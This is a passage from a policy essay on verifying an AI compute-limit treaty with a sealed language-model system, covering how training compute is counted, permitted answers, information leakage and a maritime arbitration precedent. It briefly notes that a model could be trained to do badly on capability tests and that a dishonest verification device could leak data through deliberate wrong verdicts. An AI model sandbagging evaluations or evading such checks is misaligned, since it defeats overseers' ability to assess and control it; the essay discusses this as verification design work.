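The language model only needs to do the judging, and an ordinary program can do the arithmetic. If cᵢ is the number of operations in log entry i, and wᵢ is 1 when that entry belongs to the run and 0 otherwise, the total is C = Σ wᵢcᵢ. The answer is yes if C is greater than 10²⁶. Once the period, the place and A's responsibility are settled, the only thing left to interpret is whether each entry belongs to the run.

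### Four totals from the same logs

Together with pre-training alone, the totals given earlier make four readings of A's logs.

| What "training run" includes | Total operations | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Those two and the synthetic data | 1.15 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| All four entries, with the abandoned attempt | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

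A complies on two readings and fails on the other two, and there is a case for each. Pre-training is a single job with a beginning and an end, which is what engineers often mean by a run. Reinforcement learning changes the same parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), so leaving it out is odd. The synthetic data helped make the model capable. The abandoned attempt was part of the same project, and a treaty meant to warn B about A's projects could reasonably cover it.

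If pre-training always counts, four more combinations are possible. In one of them, a lawyer might treat reinforcement learning as a separate run but include the synthetic data because A generated it for pre-training. The total is then exactly 1.00 × 10²⁶, so A has complied if the limit applies "above" that figure but not if it applies "at or above" it.

On the second reading, A is only 5 × 10²⁴ operations below the limit, so a dispute about a single job can change the answer only if the job is larger than that. The drafters won't know the size of A's jobs, but they can expect such disputes over activities that use a large share of developers' computing, and should define those activities first.

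### Ambiguity, vagueness and gaps

Wording can fail in several ways, and each needs a different repair. A term is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning, and vague if it has one meaning but no sharp boundary. A gap is a case that neither side foresaw.

A current draft treaty is ambiguous about how to count the operations used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Its definitions count pre-training and post-training as separate training runs, but its commentary describes the limits as applying to "the total operations used to train an AI".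 If we apply this wording to A's logs, the largest run is 8.0 × 10²⁵ operations under the definitions, while the commentary points to at least 9.5 × 10²⁵.

The same draft has a second ambiguity. It bans post-training runs above 10²³ operations and defines post-training broadly enough to cover new models as well as old ones, but the commentary says the ban is meant for models that existed before the agreement. Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 5 × 10²³ operations and then gives it 2 × 10²³ operations of reinforcement learning. The text forbids the second run, but the commentary suggests that the drafters weren't considering such a case. A system faithful to the text and one faithful to the drafters' intent could give opposite answers. Scher and colleagues offer the text only as an illustration that negotiators would have to revise. But they are specialists who agree with each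 other, and rival delegations would probably write something more ambiguous.

Scher and colleagues' definition of an AI chip is vague. It covers chips "designed primarily for AI computations", and although everyone understands "primarily", some chips will be borderline. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no sharp boundary, so they base the main duties on computing capacity instead. The parties must monitor any cluster of chips that could train or run AI and has more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This replaces most of the vague term with a number, though someone must still decide whether a cluster "could" train or run AI.

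Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, identifies a likely gap in an agreement much like the one between A and B, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. He points out that a reasoning model can gain new abilities by using more computing when it answers, without any new training run. The term "training run" is clear in that case, but it doesn't cover abilities gained this way.

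Drafters can repair an ambiguity by choosing one meaning. They can reduce vagueness by setting a number or listing examples on each side of the line, though some borderline cases will remain. Gaps are harder to fix because nobody can list what they have not foreseen, but the parties can agree on a default, such as allowing anything outside the wording until they amend it. Without a default, a system that fills a gap is writing part of the treaty. The permitted answers can include one for reporting the gap, and can also determine what happens when several readings remain possible.

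### How existing texts count training compute

The most detailed public rules on counting training compute (the total operations that go into training a model) come from the European Union's AI Act. The Act was written to regulate companies, not hostile states, but it deals with the same logs. If a model's training compute passes a threshold, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* puts at 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider may face extra duties.

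Recital 111 of the Act includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission explains how to apply this in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), where it tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds on an existing model's parameters, it must also count the compute used to train that model.

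The exclusions matter just as much. A provider need not count:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public data;
- tests that do not improve the model;
- research that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", including failed experiments with synthetic data;
- the training of a parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an older model's outputs;
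- the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores outputs during reinforcement learning.

For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changes in the parameters. The table applies the two EU counts and Scher and colleagues' definitions to A's logs. It uses their counting methods but keeps the invented limit of 10²⁶, because A's pre-training alone would exceed the real thresholds in both texts.

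| Entry in A's logs | EU, systemic risk | EU, other models | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | One run |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | A separate run |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless public | Does not count | Probably not a run |
| Abandoned attempt | Depends on reuse | Depends on reuse | A separate run |
| Figure to compare with 10²⁶, without reuse | 1.15 × 10²⁶ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | 8.0 × 10²⁵ |

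Three careful definitions therefore produce the first three readings of A's logs. If A reused the abandoned attempt, the broader EU count also produces the fourth. The guidelines do not mention abandoned training runs, but their exclusion for lessons learnt by humans would fit if A's engineers learned from the failure and deleted everything. If the engineers instead started the next job from the parameters they had saved, the attempt would count under the rule on existing parameters. A's log entry does not show which happened, so the system would have to check other records.

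The table includes "probably" because Scher and colleagues have no express rule on synthetic data. Generating data does not optimise a model's parameters, so it seems to fall outside their definition of a training run. A separate definition, of the methods used to create advanced models, lists data generation next to training algorithms, which suggests that the drafters distinguished the two. But that list ends with "other training methods", which suggests that data generation is itself a training method, so the context does not settle the question.

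Even the word "operation" is open to dispute. The European Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Scher and colleagues use either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. Suppose A did its pre-training in 32-bit arithmetic, and each operation counts as two at 16 bits. Under the second rule, pre-training alone then comes to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts A over the limit on all four readings.

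The agreed question must also state how accurate the figures have to be. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. At that margin, a company that honestly reports 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations may have used anything from about 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.24 × 10²⁶. The ranges for the other three totals also include 10²⁶. A regulator can work with this uncertainty because it can ask the company for more information, but A and B would have no firm answer on any reading of the question. They avoid this problem only because everyone in the invented case accepts A's figures as exact.

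### Redrafting the question

The first version of the question was "Did A carry out a training run above 10²⁶ operations?" A second version could deal directly with the four entries:

> Did A use more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run that ended in 2027? Count pre-training, reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data for the run, including discarded samples. Do not count abandoned attempts.

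This settles the original dispute. The total is 1.15 × 10²⁶ and the answer is yes. But the new wording also gives A two ways to get a different answer next time. A can divide a run, as in the earlier example of two jobs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each, and claim that the jobs are separate runs. The drafters also excluded abandoned attempts to be fair to A, but A can exploit this by training a model for 9 × 10²⁵ operations, calling the attempt abandoned, and starting a "new" run from the saved parameters.

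A third version could count by model instead of by run:

> In 2027, did A complete any model whose history includes more than 10²⁶ operations? A model's history consists of every job that produced or changed the parameters it descends from, and the generation of all synthetic data for those jobs.

The divided run now comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, whether A calls it one run or two. An abandoned attempt counts only if A builds on its parameters. The date also causes less trouble, because operations A performed in 2026 still count towards a model completed in 2027. A could still dispute when a model is complete, since developers often continue training after release.

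The third version could burden ordinary developers. Suppose a small company in A downloads a foreign model trained with 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10²⁴. The model's total training is now 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations, so A must declare it, although the company did only about 3% of the training. A and B may not want that. If they exempt foreign models, they will have to decide whether the exemption covers a model that A's own companies trained abroad.

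Distillation also remains a problem. Suppose A trains a teacher model with 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations, spends 0.5 × 10²⁵ having it write training material, and trains a student on that material with 6.0 × 10²⁵. The student does not descend from the teacher's parameters, so its history includes only the last two amounts, a total of 6.5 × 10²⁵. Adding the teacher's training would make it 1.55 × 10²⁶. The Commission leaves out the teacher's training, and Scher and colleagues have no explicit rule. A rule that always included teachers would be hard to apply, because a model trained on text from the web has probably learned something from the published outputs of many other models.

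| Dispute | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Open | Counts | Counts |
| Abandoned attempt | Open | Never counts | Counts if A reuses its parameters |
| Run split in two | Open | Open | Counts as one total |
| Teacher in distillation | Open | Not on the list | Does not count |
| Foreign model that A fine-tunes | Open | Open | Whole history counts |

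Software that refines rules automatically may help find unclear wording during testing. Redrafting could go on indefinitely, but the drafters can reasonably stop when the remaining disputes involve too little computing to change the answer or are too unlikely to arise to be worth another month of talks. The dispute over distillation meets neither condition, so A and B should settle it.

One political difficulty is that A knows what is in its logs. If the parties write the question after B has made its accusation, A will want a definition that leaves out synthetic data, and B may guess from A's insistence that A has generated a lot of it. The negotiation then reveals some of what the sealed system was meant to protect. As with the interpretive rule, A and B can reduce the problem by settling the wording in advance and applying it to both states.

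The third version of the question also raises a problem of authority, because it covers a model's whole history, while the treaty limits a "training run". A could fairly object that the system had answered a question that goes beyond the treaty's terms. The delegations therefore need to adopt the new wording formally, as an agreed interpretation or an amendment, rather than let technical staff insert it as a clarification.

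### Exact rules and standards

The drafters could use a standard such as "count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities" instead of extending the list. This would cover a divided run, techniques not yet invented, and arguably a teacher model. The European Commission starts from such a standard because it thinks the activities are too varied and change too quickly for a precise and complete list. It then adds examples of what counts and what does not, and reserves the right to change them.

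With an exact rule, A can work out before it starts a job whether it will have to declare the job. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps are common in international agreements and prevent disputes over qualitative language. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. An exact rule is also easier to test, because testers can calculate the right answer for an invented set of logs and compare it with the system's answer.

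But a state can obey an exact rule and still defeat its purpose. Under the EU's treatment of public data, for example, A could lower its count from 1.15 × 10²⁶ to 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations by publishing its synthetic data, and the model would be just as capable. The result could be worse with a sealed system. The system might find a note in which A's engineers discuss dividing a run to avoid the treaty. Under the second version of the question, it might still have to answer that A did not exceed the limit, and that answer would reassure B.

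An exact rule can also fail without anybody evading it. Daley notes that more efficient training could let a compliant run produce the result the limit was meant to prevent. If methods become twice as efficient, 5 × 10²⁵ operations will achieve what 10²⁶ did when the parties signed. The EU has the opposite problem, because its threshold dates from 2023 and covers more and more models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite appeals from experts and governments.

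The parties can plan to revise the number, but rivals may find that hard. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body may change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each member has a veto, so a member that benefits from the old number can keep it. Experts also cannot simply calculate the right number. Daley recalls that in 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and neither came from seismology.

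A standard avoids much of this but gives more power to whoever applies it. The EU limits that power, since the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Courts also publish reasons, so a vague standard usually becomes clearer as cases accumulate. One-word answers do not make it clearer, and after ten of them A and B might know no more about whether distillation "contributes to capabilities" than they did at the start. Standards therefore suit a sealed system less well than they suit a court.

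The best arrangement is probably an exact count with a narrow standard against evasion. The draft by Scher and colleagues does something similar for chips. It sets a numerical limit on unmonitored clusters and forbids parties to break up, conceal or reassign chips to escape it. For A and B, the equivalent would be "treat separate jobs as one run if A divided them to stay below the limit". The weakness of this clause is that the system must establish why A divided the jobs, and A can keep its reasons out of writing. Counting a model's whole history toward the limit covers the same evasion without any inquiry into motive. Drafters should use a rule about effects where they can write one, and keep the test of purpose for schemes that such a rule would miss.

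### Nuclear warhead checks with no judgment left

Nuclear inspectors have nearly reached the limit of what exact questions can do. An inspector may need to confirm that a closed container holds part of a nuclear weapon, while the owner has to keep the weapon's design secret. Engineers solved this problem with an information barrier, which encloses the detectors and lets only unclassified results out. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* explains that even the comparison of measurements with a threshold takes place inside the barrier.

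The inspector's question has to fit this device. SIPRI, a Swedish institute for peace research, defines an attribute as a property whose presence or absence inspectors can establish with a yes or no, "without revealing quantitative information". The attribute must also be relevant, measurable and acceptable to all parties. MacArthur (2001) specified a system with a neutron detector and a gamma-ray detector. The system uses their readings to determine whether plutonium is present, its isotope ratio, its mass and whether it is metallic, then compares each result with an unclassified threshold.

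American laboratories showed a system with six attributes to a Russian delegation in the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration of 2000. These were the thresholds:

| Attribute | Threshold in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Its characteristic peaks stand out by 5 standard deviations |
| Isotopes suit a weapon | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 |
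| Mass | 500 grams |
| Age | Separated from americium before 1 January 1997 |
| Symmetry | Less than 15% variation among eight groups of detectors |
| Absence of oxide | Two limits, one on excess neutrons and one on a gamma-ray peak from oxygen |

The designers chose these numbers only for the demonstration, but kept them consistent with earlier talks between the two countries. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the Russian visitors selected a sample of plutonium oxide for a second measurement to see whether the system would respond consistently. The hosts also showed that the system would shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier. *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* describes a later device, for a joint American and British exercise in 2011, that further limited what the inspector sees. It measured plutonium mass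 and, in its most restricted mode, displayed only whether the mass passed the threshold.

Nobody has to interpret "below 0.1" while the machine is running. Some error remains because radiation counts vary randomly. The designers expected one set of test plates to pass the isotope test by chance about 2% of the time. But the parties can calculate this kind of error and agree to accept it, which they cannot do with a disagreement about what a word means.

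However, the machine answers a narrower question than the one the inspector cares about. A symmetrical 600-gram piece of old plutonium metal with the right isotopes would pass all six tests even if it had never been in a weapon. Officials had to decide beforehand that the attributes were good enough evidence of a weapon, which could be difficult. In the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the parties agreed to use plutonium mass as an attribute but at first left its threshold blank, expecting to need different values for different stocks.

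A and B could try the same with training compute. If A's engineers had to give every job a label from an agreed list when they started it, a program could add up the labelled jobs without a language model. B would then worry about whether the engineers had labelled the jobs honestly. To check, someone would have to read job records and engineers' notes, which is what A and B wanted the language model to do.

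### Why "is this capability dangerous?" resists thresholds

States worry about training compute mainly because of what the resulting models might do, so they may prefer to ask about that directly. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe this as a move from asking whether a substance is present to asking whether a capability is dangerous. They note that some earlier inspections did not require this kind of evaluation.

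The drafters can replace the word "dangerous" with a score, so that a sealed system could answer the question without interpreting anything. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule that training must stop if a model's offensive cyber capabilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. For A and B, the question might become "Does the model solve at least 60 of these 100 hacking tasks, with these tools, within an hour each?"

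However, the score is a much weaker guide to danger than plutonium is to a weapon. A plutonium weapon cannot work without plutonium, so an inspector who finds none can rule out such a weapon. A model that solves only 40 tasks may solve 80 with better tools or more time, and A could train it to do badly on tests. In its 2026 *Summary* of methods for verifying AI agreements, MIRI judged that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

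Danger also depends on facts outside the model. A model that finds software flaws is a threat if criminals can use it on unpatched systems, but a help if their owners use it first. The same score could therefore mean different things in March and in September. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 inspection protocols still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A and B would have to keep replacing both the tasks and the pass mark.

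Scher and colleagues faced this problem in their draft. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. They would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developers train it. Their draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the compute limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence. A sealed system could apply this presumption by counting operations, without assessing whether a model is dangerous. But the presumption does not cover a developer who stays under the limit and still produces a dangerous model.

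## Fixing the permitted answers

Suppose A and B cannot agree on a redraft and keep the first version of their question, "Did A carry out a training run above 10²⁶ operations?" They still have to decide which answers the sealed system may release. The drafters identified four readings of "training run". A's logs are below the limit under two of them and above it under the other two. If the only permitted answers are yes and no, the system has to choose between these readings, even if the delegations deliberately left the term undefined. The list of permitted answers therefore affects the interpretation as much as a definition would.

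### What a yes or no leaves out

B could not tell from a "no" that the system had chosen between readings, because B would receive the same answer if A's training had been far below the limit on every reading. But A knows its own totals, so it can work out that the system took one of the narrow readings and plan its next project accordingly.

A list of two answers also needs a default, like the "second" that covers a tie in the millionaires' prompt from Shumailov and colleagues. Here the default would be "no", and it could mean any of these:

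- A stayed below the limit on every reading;
- the system resolved an ambiguity in A's favour;
- the logs did not contain enough to decide;
- A did something that the drafters had not foreseen.

B would want to respond differently to each. The parties could instead make "yes" the default by telling the system to answer yes unless it can establish that A stayed below the limit. Doubtful cases would then count against A, so neither default is neutral.

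### Answers for unclear wording and missing evidence

A third answer, "the question does not decide this case", would let the system leave open what the delegations left open. Letting an AI decline to answer has some theoretical support. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) studies collections of mathematical problems that people can state in many equivalent ways. One example asks how to divide time between two chemotherapy treatments so that the patient gets a fixed dose as quickly as possible, where the dosage rates can be given as fractions or as computer programs that calculate them.

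If each problem comes in exactly one wording, some program will always answer correctly. But a program that accepts every equivalent wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. A program that is never wrong must therefore sometimes output "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a useful program of this kind exists. It runs for as long as the user allows, then either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or gives up. It always gives up on a problem that has more than one correct solution.

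This is only weak support for A and B. The wording of their question is fixed, although engineers can describe the same training in many ways in the logs. The proof also concerns arithmetic, where a right answer exists, and doesn't estimate how often a model will misread a treaty. A better argument for the third answer is that both "yes" and "no" would be inaccurate accounts of what the two states agreed if they never shared a view on synthetic data.

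If the system is allowed a third answer, "I don't know", it may give that answer too often. A program that always gave it would make no mistakes, but it would be useless. The inspected party could also encourage this answer by keeping confusing records. If the treaty attaches no consequence to the third answer, it will in effect acquit that party.

Separate answers for unclear wording and insufficient evidence would reduce this problem. Both delegations are responsible for unclear wording and have to fix it together, while A is responsible for missing records. If one answer covered both cases, A could withhold its job records and let B think the treaty's wording was at fault.

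Sometimes both answers apply. Suppose the figure for the synthetic data were missing from A's logs. The two narrow readings would still give "no". The widest would give "yes", because the other three entries already add up to 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations. Only the reading that counts synthetic data but leaves out the abandoned attempt would depend on the missing figure. The system should report unclear wording, because the readings would give different answers whatever the figure was. The parties need to agree on this order of priority in advance.

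The list could also have an answer for each reading. For A's logs, the system would report "no, no, yes, yes" and leave the delegations to argue about which definition is right. The system would no longer choose between the listed readings, though it would still have to decide which log entries are, for example, reinforcement learning. This approach doesn't help with a reading that nobody listed, and each state would probably quote the half of the result that suited it.

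| Permitted answers | Result for A's logs | Who settles the ambiguity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes; no | Either one | The system | B cannot see that there was an ambiguity |
| Yes; no; the question does not decide this case | The question does not decide this case | The delegations | Does not separate bad wording from missing records |
| Yes; no; wording unclear; evidence insufficient | Wording unclear | The delegations | Needs an order of priority |
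| Yes or no for each listed reading | No, no, yes, yes | The delegations | Reveals more about the logs |

### Four ways to combine the readings

Even with a longer list, the parties have to say when a doubt is serious enough to prevent a plain yes or no. Suppose the system gives each reading a weight for how well the text and the record support it, and the weights add up to 1. These weights are invented:

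| What "training run" includes | Total operations | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.40 | Compliant |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.05 | Compliant |
| Those two and the synthetic data | 1.15 × 10²⁶ | 0.30 | Breach |
| All four entries | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 0.25 | Breach |

There are at least four reasonable rules for turning these weights into an answer, and they do not agree.

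| Rule | Result for A's logs | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the single most likely reading | Compliant, at 0.40 | Depends on how the list divides the readings |
| Add up the weights on each side | Breach, at 0.55 against 0.45 | Both states equally |
| Find a breach only if every reasonable reading does | No breach found | B |
| Clear A only if every reasonable reading does | A not cleared | A |

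If the system follows the most likely reading, its answer depends on how finely the drafters divided the alternatives. The two readings that find a breach differ only over the abandoned attempt. If the drafters had left that point aside and listed them as one reading, it would have a weight of 0.55 and A would be in breach. A state could therefore change the answer by asking for finer distinctions among the readings it dislikes.

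Adding up the weights avoids this, but a small error can reverse the result. If the system moved 0.06 from the synthetic-data reading to either of the narrow ones, the weight for breach would fall to 0.49. It is also unclear what the weights measure. If both states meant the same thing and the record is merely incomplete, 0.30 can be the probability that they meant to include synthetic data but not the abandoned attempt. It can't be that probability if they never had a common meaning, because then there is no shared intention to estimate.

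The two rules that require every reading to agree need a test for which readings are reasonable, but not precise weights. Excluding readings weighted below 0.10 would remove only the second reading and change nothing. Each new reading that the system accepts as reasonable can help only A if a finding of breach requires every reading to agree, and only B if clearance does. The delegations should therefore expect to argue over the list of readings as hard as they did over the question.

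Choosing among these rules means choosing a burden of proof. Let P be the total weight for breach, F the harm from a false accusation and M the harm from missing a real breach. If the weights are probabilities, the expected harm is (1 − P)F from finding a breach and PM from finding none. Finding a breach therefore does less expected harm when P is greater than F / (F + M). If P is 0.55, the system should find a breach unless a false accusation is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as a missed breach.

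A state that fears a false alarm could start a war might set F at four times M, which requires a weight of 0.80. A state that fears a rival's secret project might instead set M at four times F, which requires only 0.20. No engineer can tell A and B which weight is correct, so A and B have to negotiate it, like the interpretive rule, before they know whose logs the system will read first.

State A need not bear the same burden for unclear wording as for incomplete evidence. Both states wrote the question, so it would be unfair to treat A as guilty because the wording is unclear. But only A keeps the logs, so it is reasonable for A to bear the risk that they are incomplete, provided the treaty specified in advance which records A had to keep.

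A workable arrangement would have the system answer "yes" if every reasonable reading gives yes, "no" if every one gives no, and "wording unclear" if they differ. It would answer "evidence insufficient" if it lacked the records to reach a result. The treaty would then attach a consequence to each answer. For "wording unclear", it might treat A as compliant for the time being and require both delegations to amend the text within 60 days. For "evidence insufficient", it might require A to supply the records by a deadline, after which the system would count the missing computing against A. The "wording unclear" rule has a drawback for B, because A avoids a finding of breach even though its logs show a breach under two of the four readings. But B learns that the wording needs repair, which it would not have learned from a bare "no".

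### What each answer costs in secrecy

Adding permitted answers can let the system reveal more about the logs. If the system chooses one answer from a list of n, it reveals at most log₂ n bits on average, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. A choice between yes and no reveals at most 1 bit, a choice among three answers at most about 1.58 bits, and a choice among four at most 2 bits.

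In the running example, separate results for the four readings can reveal at most log₂ 5 bits, or about 2.32. Each reading includes everything in the narrower ones, so once one exceeds the limit, all the wider ones do too. Only five patterns of results are therefore possible, fewer than the 16 needed to reveal 4 bits.

These are upper limits, and a predictable answer reveals less. If B already thinks there is an 80% chance of a "no", a truthful yes or no reveals about 0.72 bits on average. The number of bits is a poor measure of how much a disclosure harms A. From "no, no, yes, yes", B learns that synthetic data takes A over the limit, and A may care about that more than about the rest of the pattern.

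Repeated questions are a greater danger. Suppose the parties have settled that synthetic data counts and abandoned attempts do not, and B knows only that A's total is somewhere between 0 and 2 × 10²⁶ operations. B can locate it by bisection, which means asking each time whether the total is above the middle of the remaining range:

| Is A's total above | Answer | Remaining range (× 10²⁶ operations) |
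|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10²⁶? | Yes | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶? | No | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| 1.25 × 10²⁶? | No | 1.0 to 1.25 |
| 1.125 × 10²⁶? | Yes | 1.125 to 1.25 |

Three more questions narrow the range to between 1.141 and 1.156 × 10²⁶. After seven one-word answers, B knows A's secret total to within about 1.4%.

Questions about meaning can also reveal A's secrets, unlike a request for a judge to clarify a ruling in an ordinary court. If B gets a "yes" and asks whether the answer would be the same without synthetic data, a "no" tells B that A generated enough synthetic data to change the answer. B could then estimate the amount by running the bisection with and without synthetic data and subtracting one total from the other. The parties should therefore ask as many questions about meaning as they can before A's logs go in, when the answers reveal nothing secret. After that, they need a limit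 on the total number of questions.

The limit also has to allow for runs that produce no answer. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, describes a system in which each state's own computers examine the same material inside the inspected party's facility. The system releases a result, in an agreed form, only if their verdicts match. Otherwise it releases nothing and an investigation begins.

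A dishonest device could leak one bit by giving a wrong verdict on purpose. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many such faults to allow before treating them as suspicious. The timing of a result can also carry information, so the inspected party's equipment would forward results in batches or at random intervals.

A mismatch could come from cheating, from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or from software that misjudged an edge case. The draft calls for an agreed investigation that always attributes the problem to either technical error or malice. For a question in ordinary language, the investigators also need to be able to conclude that the wording was unclear. If A's computer counts synthetic data and B's does not, it may be that both computers are working properly and nobody cheated.

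### Guinea-Bissau v. Senegal

The parties can reveal less by making a follow-up question conditional, so that the system answers it only if an earlier answer makes it necessary. Guinea-Bissau and Senegal agreed on a conditional question in 1985, in an arbitration with no secret material, and it left part of their sea boundary undecided. The International Court of Justice's *Arbitral Award of 31 July 1989* (1991) gives the history.

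In 1960 France and Portugal exchanged letters fixing the sea boundary between Senegal and Portuguese Guinea as a straight line at 240° from the lighthouse at Cape Roxo. The letters mentioned the territorial sea, the contiguous zone (a further strip of coastal water) and the continental shelf (the seabed farther out). After independence, Senegal maintained that the agreement bound both states, while Guinea-Bissau considered it void and wanted a new line.

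When Senegal and Guinea-Bissau drafted their arbitration agreement, Senegal proposed asking only whether the 1960 agreement had the force of law between them, while Guinea-Bissau wanted the tribunal only to draw a line. After long discussions, they put Senegal's question first. The tribunal was then to determine the line dividing their maritime territories "in the event of a negative answer to the first question", a condition Guinea-Bissau had proposed.

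Both states wanted a single line for all their waters. Senegal expected the tribunal to give them one by upholding the 1960 agreement, while Guinea-Bissau expected it to do so by rejecting the agreement. They had not agreed what should happen if the tribunal upheld the agreement but found that it covered only some of the waters.

The tribunal found this in July 1989, holding by two votes to one that the 1960 agreement had the force of law "with regard solely to the areas mentioned in that Agreement". The exclusive economic zone, the waters in which a coastal state now controls fishing and other resources, did not exist in the law of 1960, so the letters could not have divided it. Because it had found the agreement valid, the tribunal decided that it did not have to draw any other line. Farther out to sea, the two states now had a boundary on the seabed but none in the water above it.

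The tribunal's president, Julio Barberis, voted for this award but attached a declaration saying that the answer could have been more precise. He would have written that the agreement had the force of law for the three areas it mentioned, "but does not have the force of law" for the waters of the exclusive economic zone. This describes the same legal position, but Barberis thought that a partly negative answer would have given the tribunal the power to draw the missing line. Lachs (1991), in *Arbitral Award (Sep. Op. Lachs)*, observed that this view of the tribunal's powers was at variance with the one in the award.

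Guinea-Bissau asked the International Court of Justice to declare the award void, and the Court refused by eleven votes to four. It called the words of the condition "categorical" and described the tribunal's reply as "both a complete and an affirmative answer" on validity. It attributed the incomplete boundary to the wording of the arbitration agreement. But the Court asked only whether the tribunal had acted in manifest breach of its powers. Shahabuddeen (1991) pointed out in *Separate Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* that the Court did not consider whether the tribunal's interpretation was correct. The award could stand if the tribunal's reading was defensible, much as A needs only one reasonable reading in its favour if a finding of breach requires every reasonable reading to support it.

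*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (Weeramantry, 1991) makes the best argument for the other side. It lists three possible answers on validity: the 1960 agreement could bind the two states for all the zones, none of them, or only some. The arbitration agreement's preamble referred to settling "the dispute", and the tribunal was supposed to draw one boundary line on a map. Weeramantry therefore concluded that the validity question concerned the whole boundary, so "only some" was a negative answer and the tribunal should have gone on to draw the line. He relied on the arbitration agreement's purpose, while the majority put more weight on the ordinary meaning of its words. A sealed system that followed Article 31 would also have had to choose between purpose and ordinary meaning.

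The drafters could have avoided the problem with a few words. The International Court of Justice suggested that they could have told the tribunal to draw the line "taking into account" its reply on validity. It also cited a 1983 arbitration agreement in which Guinea-Bissau and the Republic of Guinea asked for a line "according to the answers given" to the earlier questions.

According to the United Nations' *Award by the Arbitral Tribunal on the Maritime Delimitation* (1985), the tribunal in that case answered every question and drew a complete line, less than a month before Guinea-Bissau signed its agreement with Senegal. But that tribunal had found that the old colonial treaty fixed no sea boundary, so the better wording was never tested on a partial answer. Senegal might also have refused that wording, since it had not wanted a tribunal to draw a new line.

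Guinea-Bissau had meanwhile filed a second case over the whole boundary. The International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation between Guinea-Bissau and Senegal* (1995) records that the two states negotiated, agreed to exploit a shared zone and dropped the case in November 1995, more than ten years after they agreed on the questions. Under the terms in the United Nations' *Management and Cooperation Agreement* (1993), they split the fish equally, while Senegal took 85% of the continental shelf's resources. They kept their existing claims to the areas that still had no boundary.

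A and B could easily make the same mistake. Suppose A later declares a large training run, and the two states agree on this pair of questions: "Is A's declaration accurate? If not, did A's undeclared training exceed 10²⁶ operations?" The system finds that every figure in the declaration is correct, but also finds a second project that A left out. If "accurate" refers only to what A declared, the answer is yes, so the second question doesn't arise and the system never reports the other project. B would receive only the "yes" and have no reason to suspect an omission, whereas Guinea-Bissau could see the word "solely" in the award, read the president's declaration and go to court.

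To prevent this, the drafters should list the possible findings, including partial ones, and write down what the system does after each. Here they could remove the condition and ask, "Whatever the answer about the declaration, did A carry out any training above 10²⁶ operations that the declaration does not cover?" Removing the condition would raise the number of possible outcomes for the pair of questions from three to four, and the maximum disclosure from about 1.58 bits to 2 bits, a small increase in exchange for an answer about the undeclared project.

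## Choosing what the system may read

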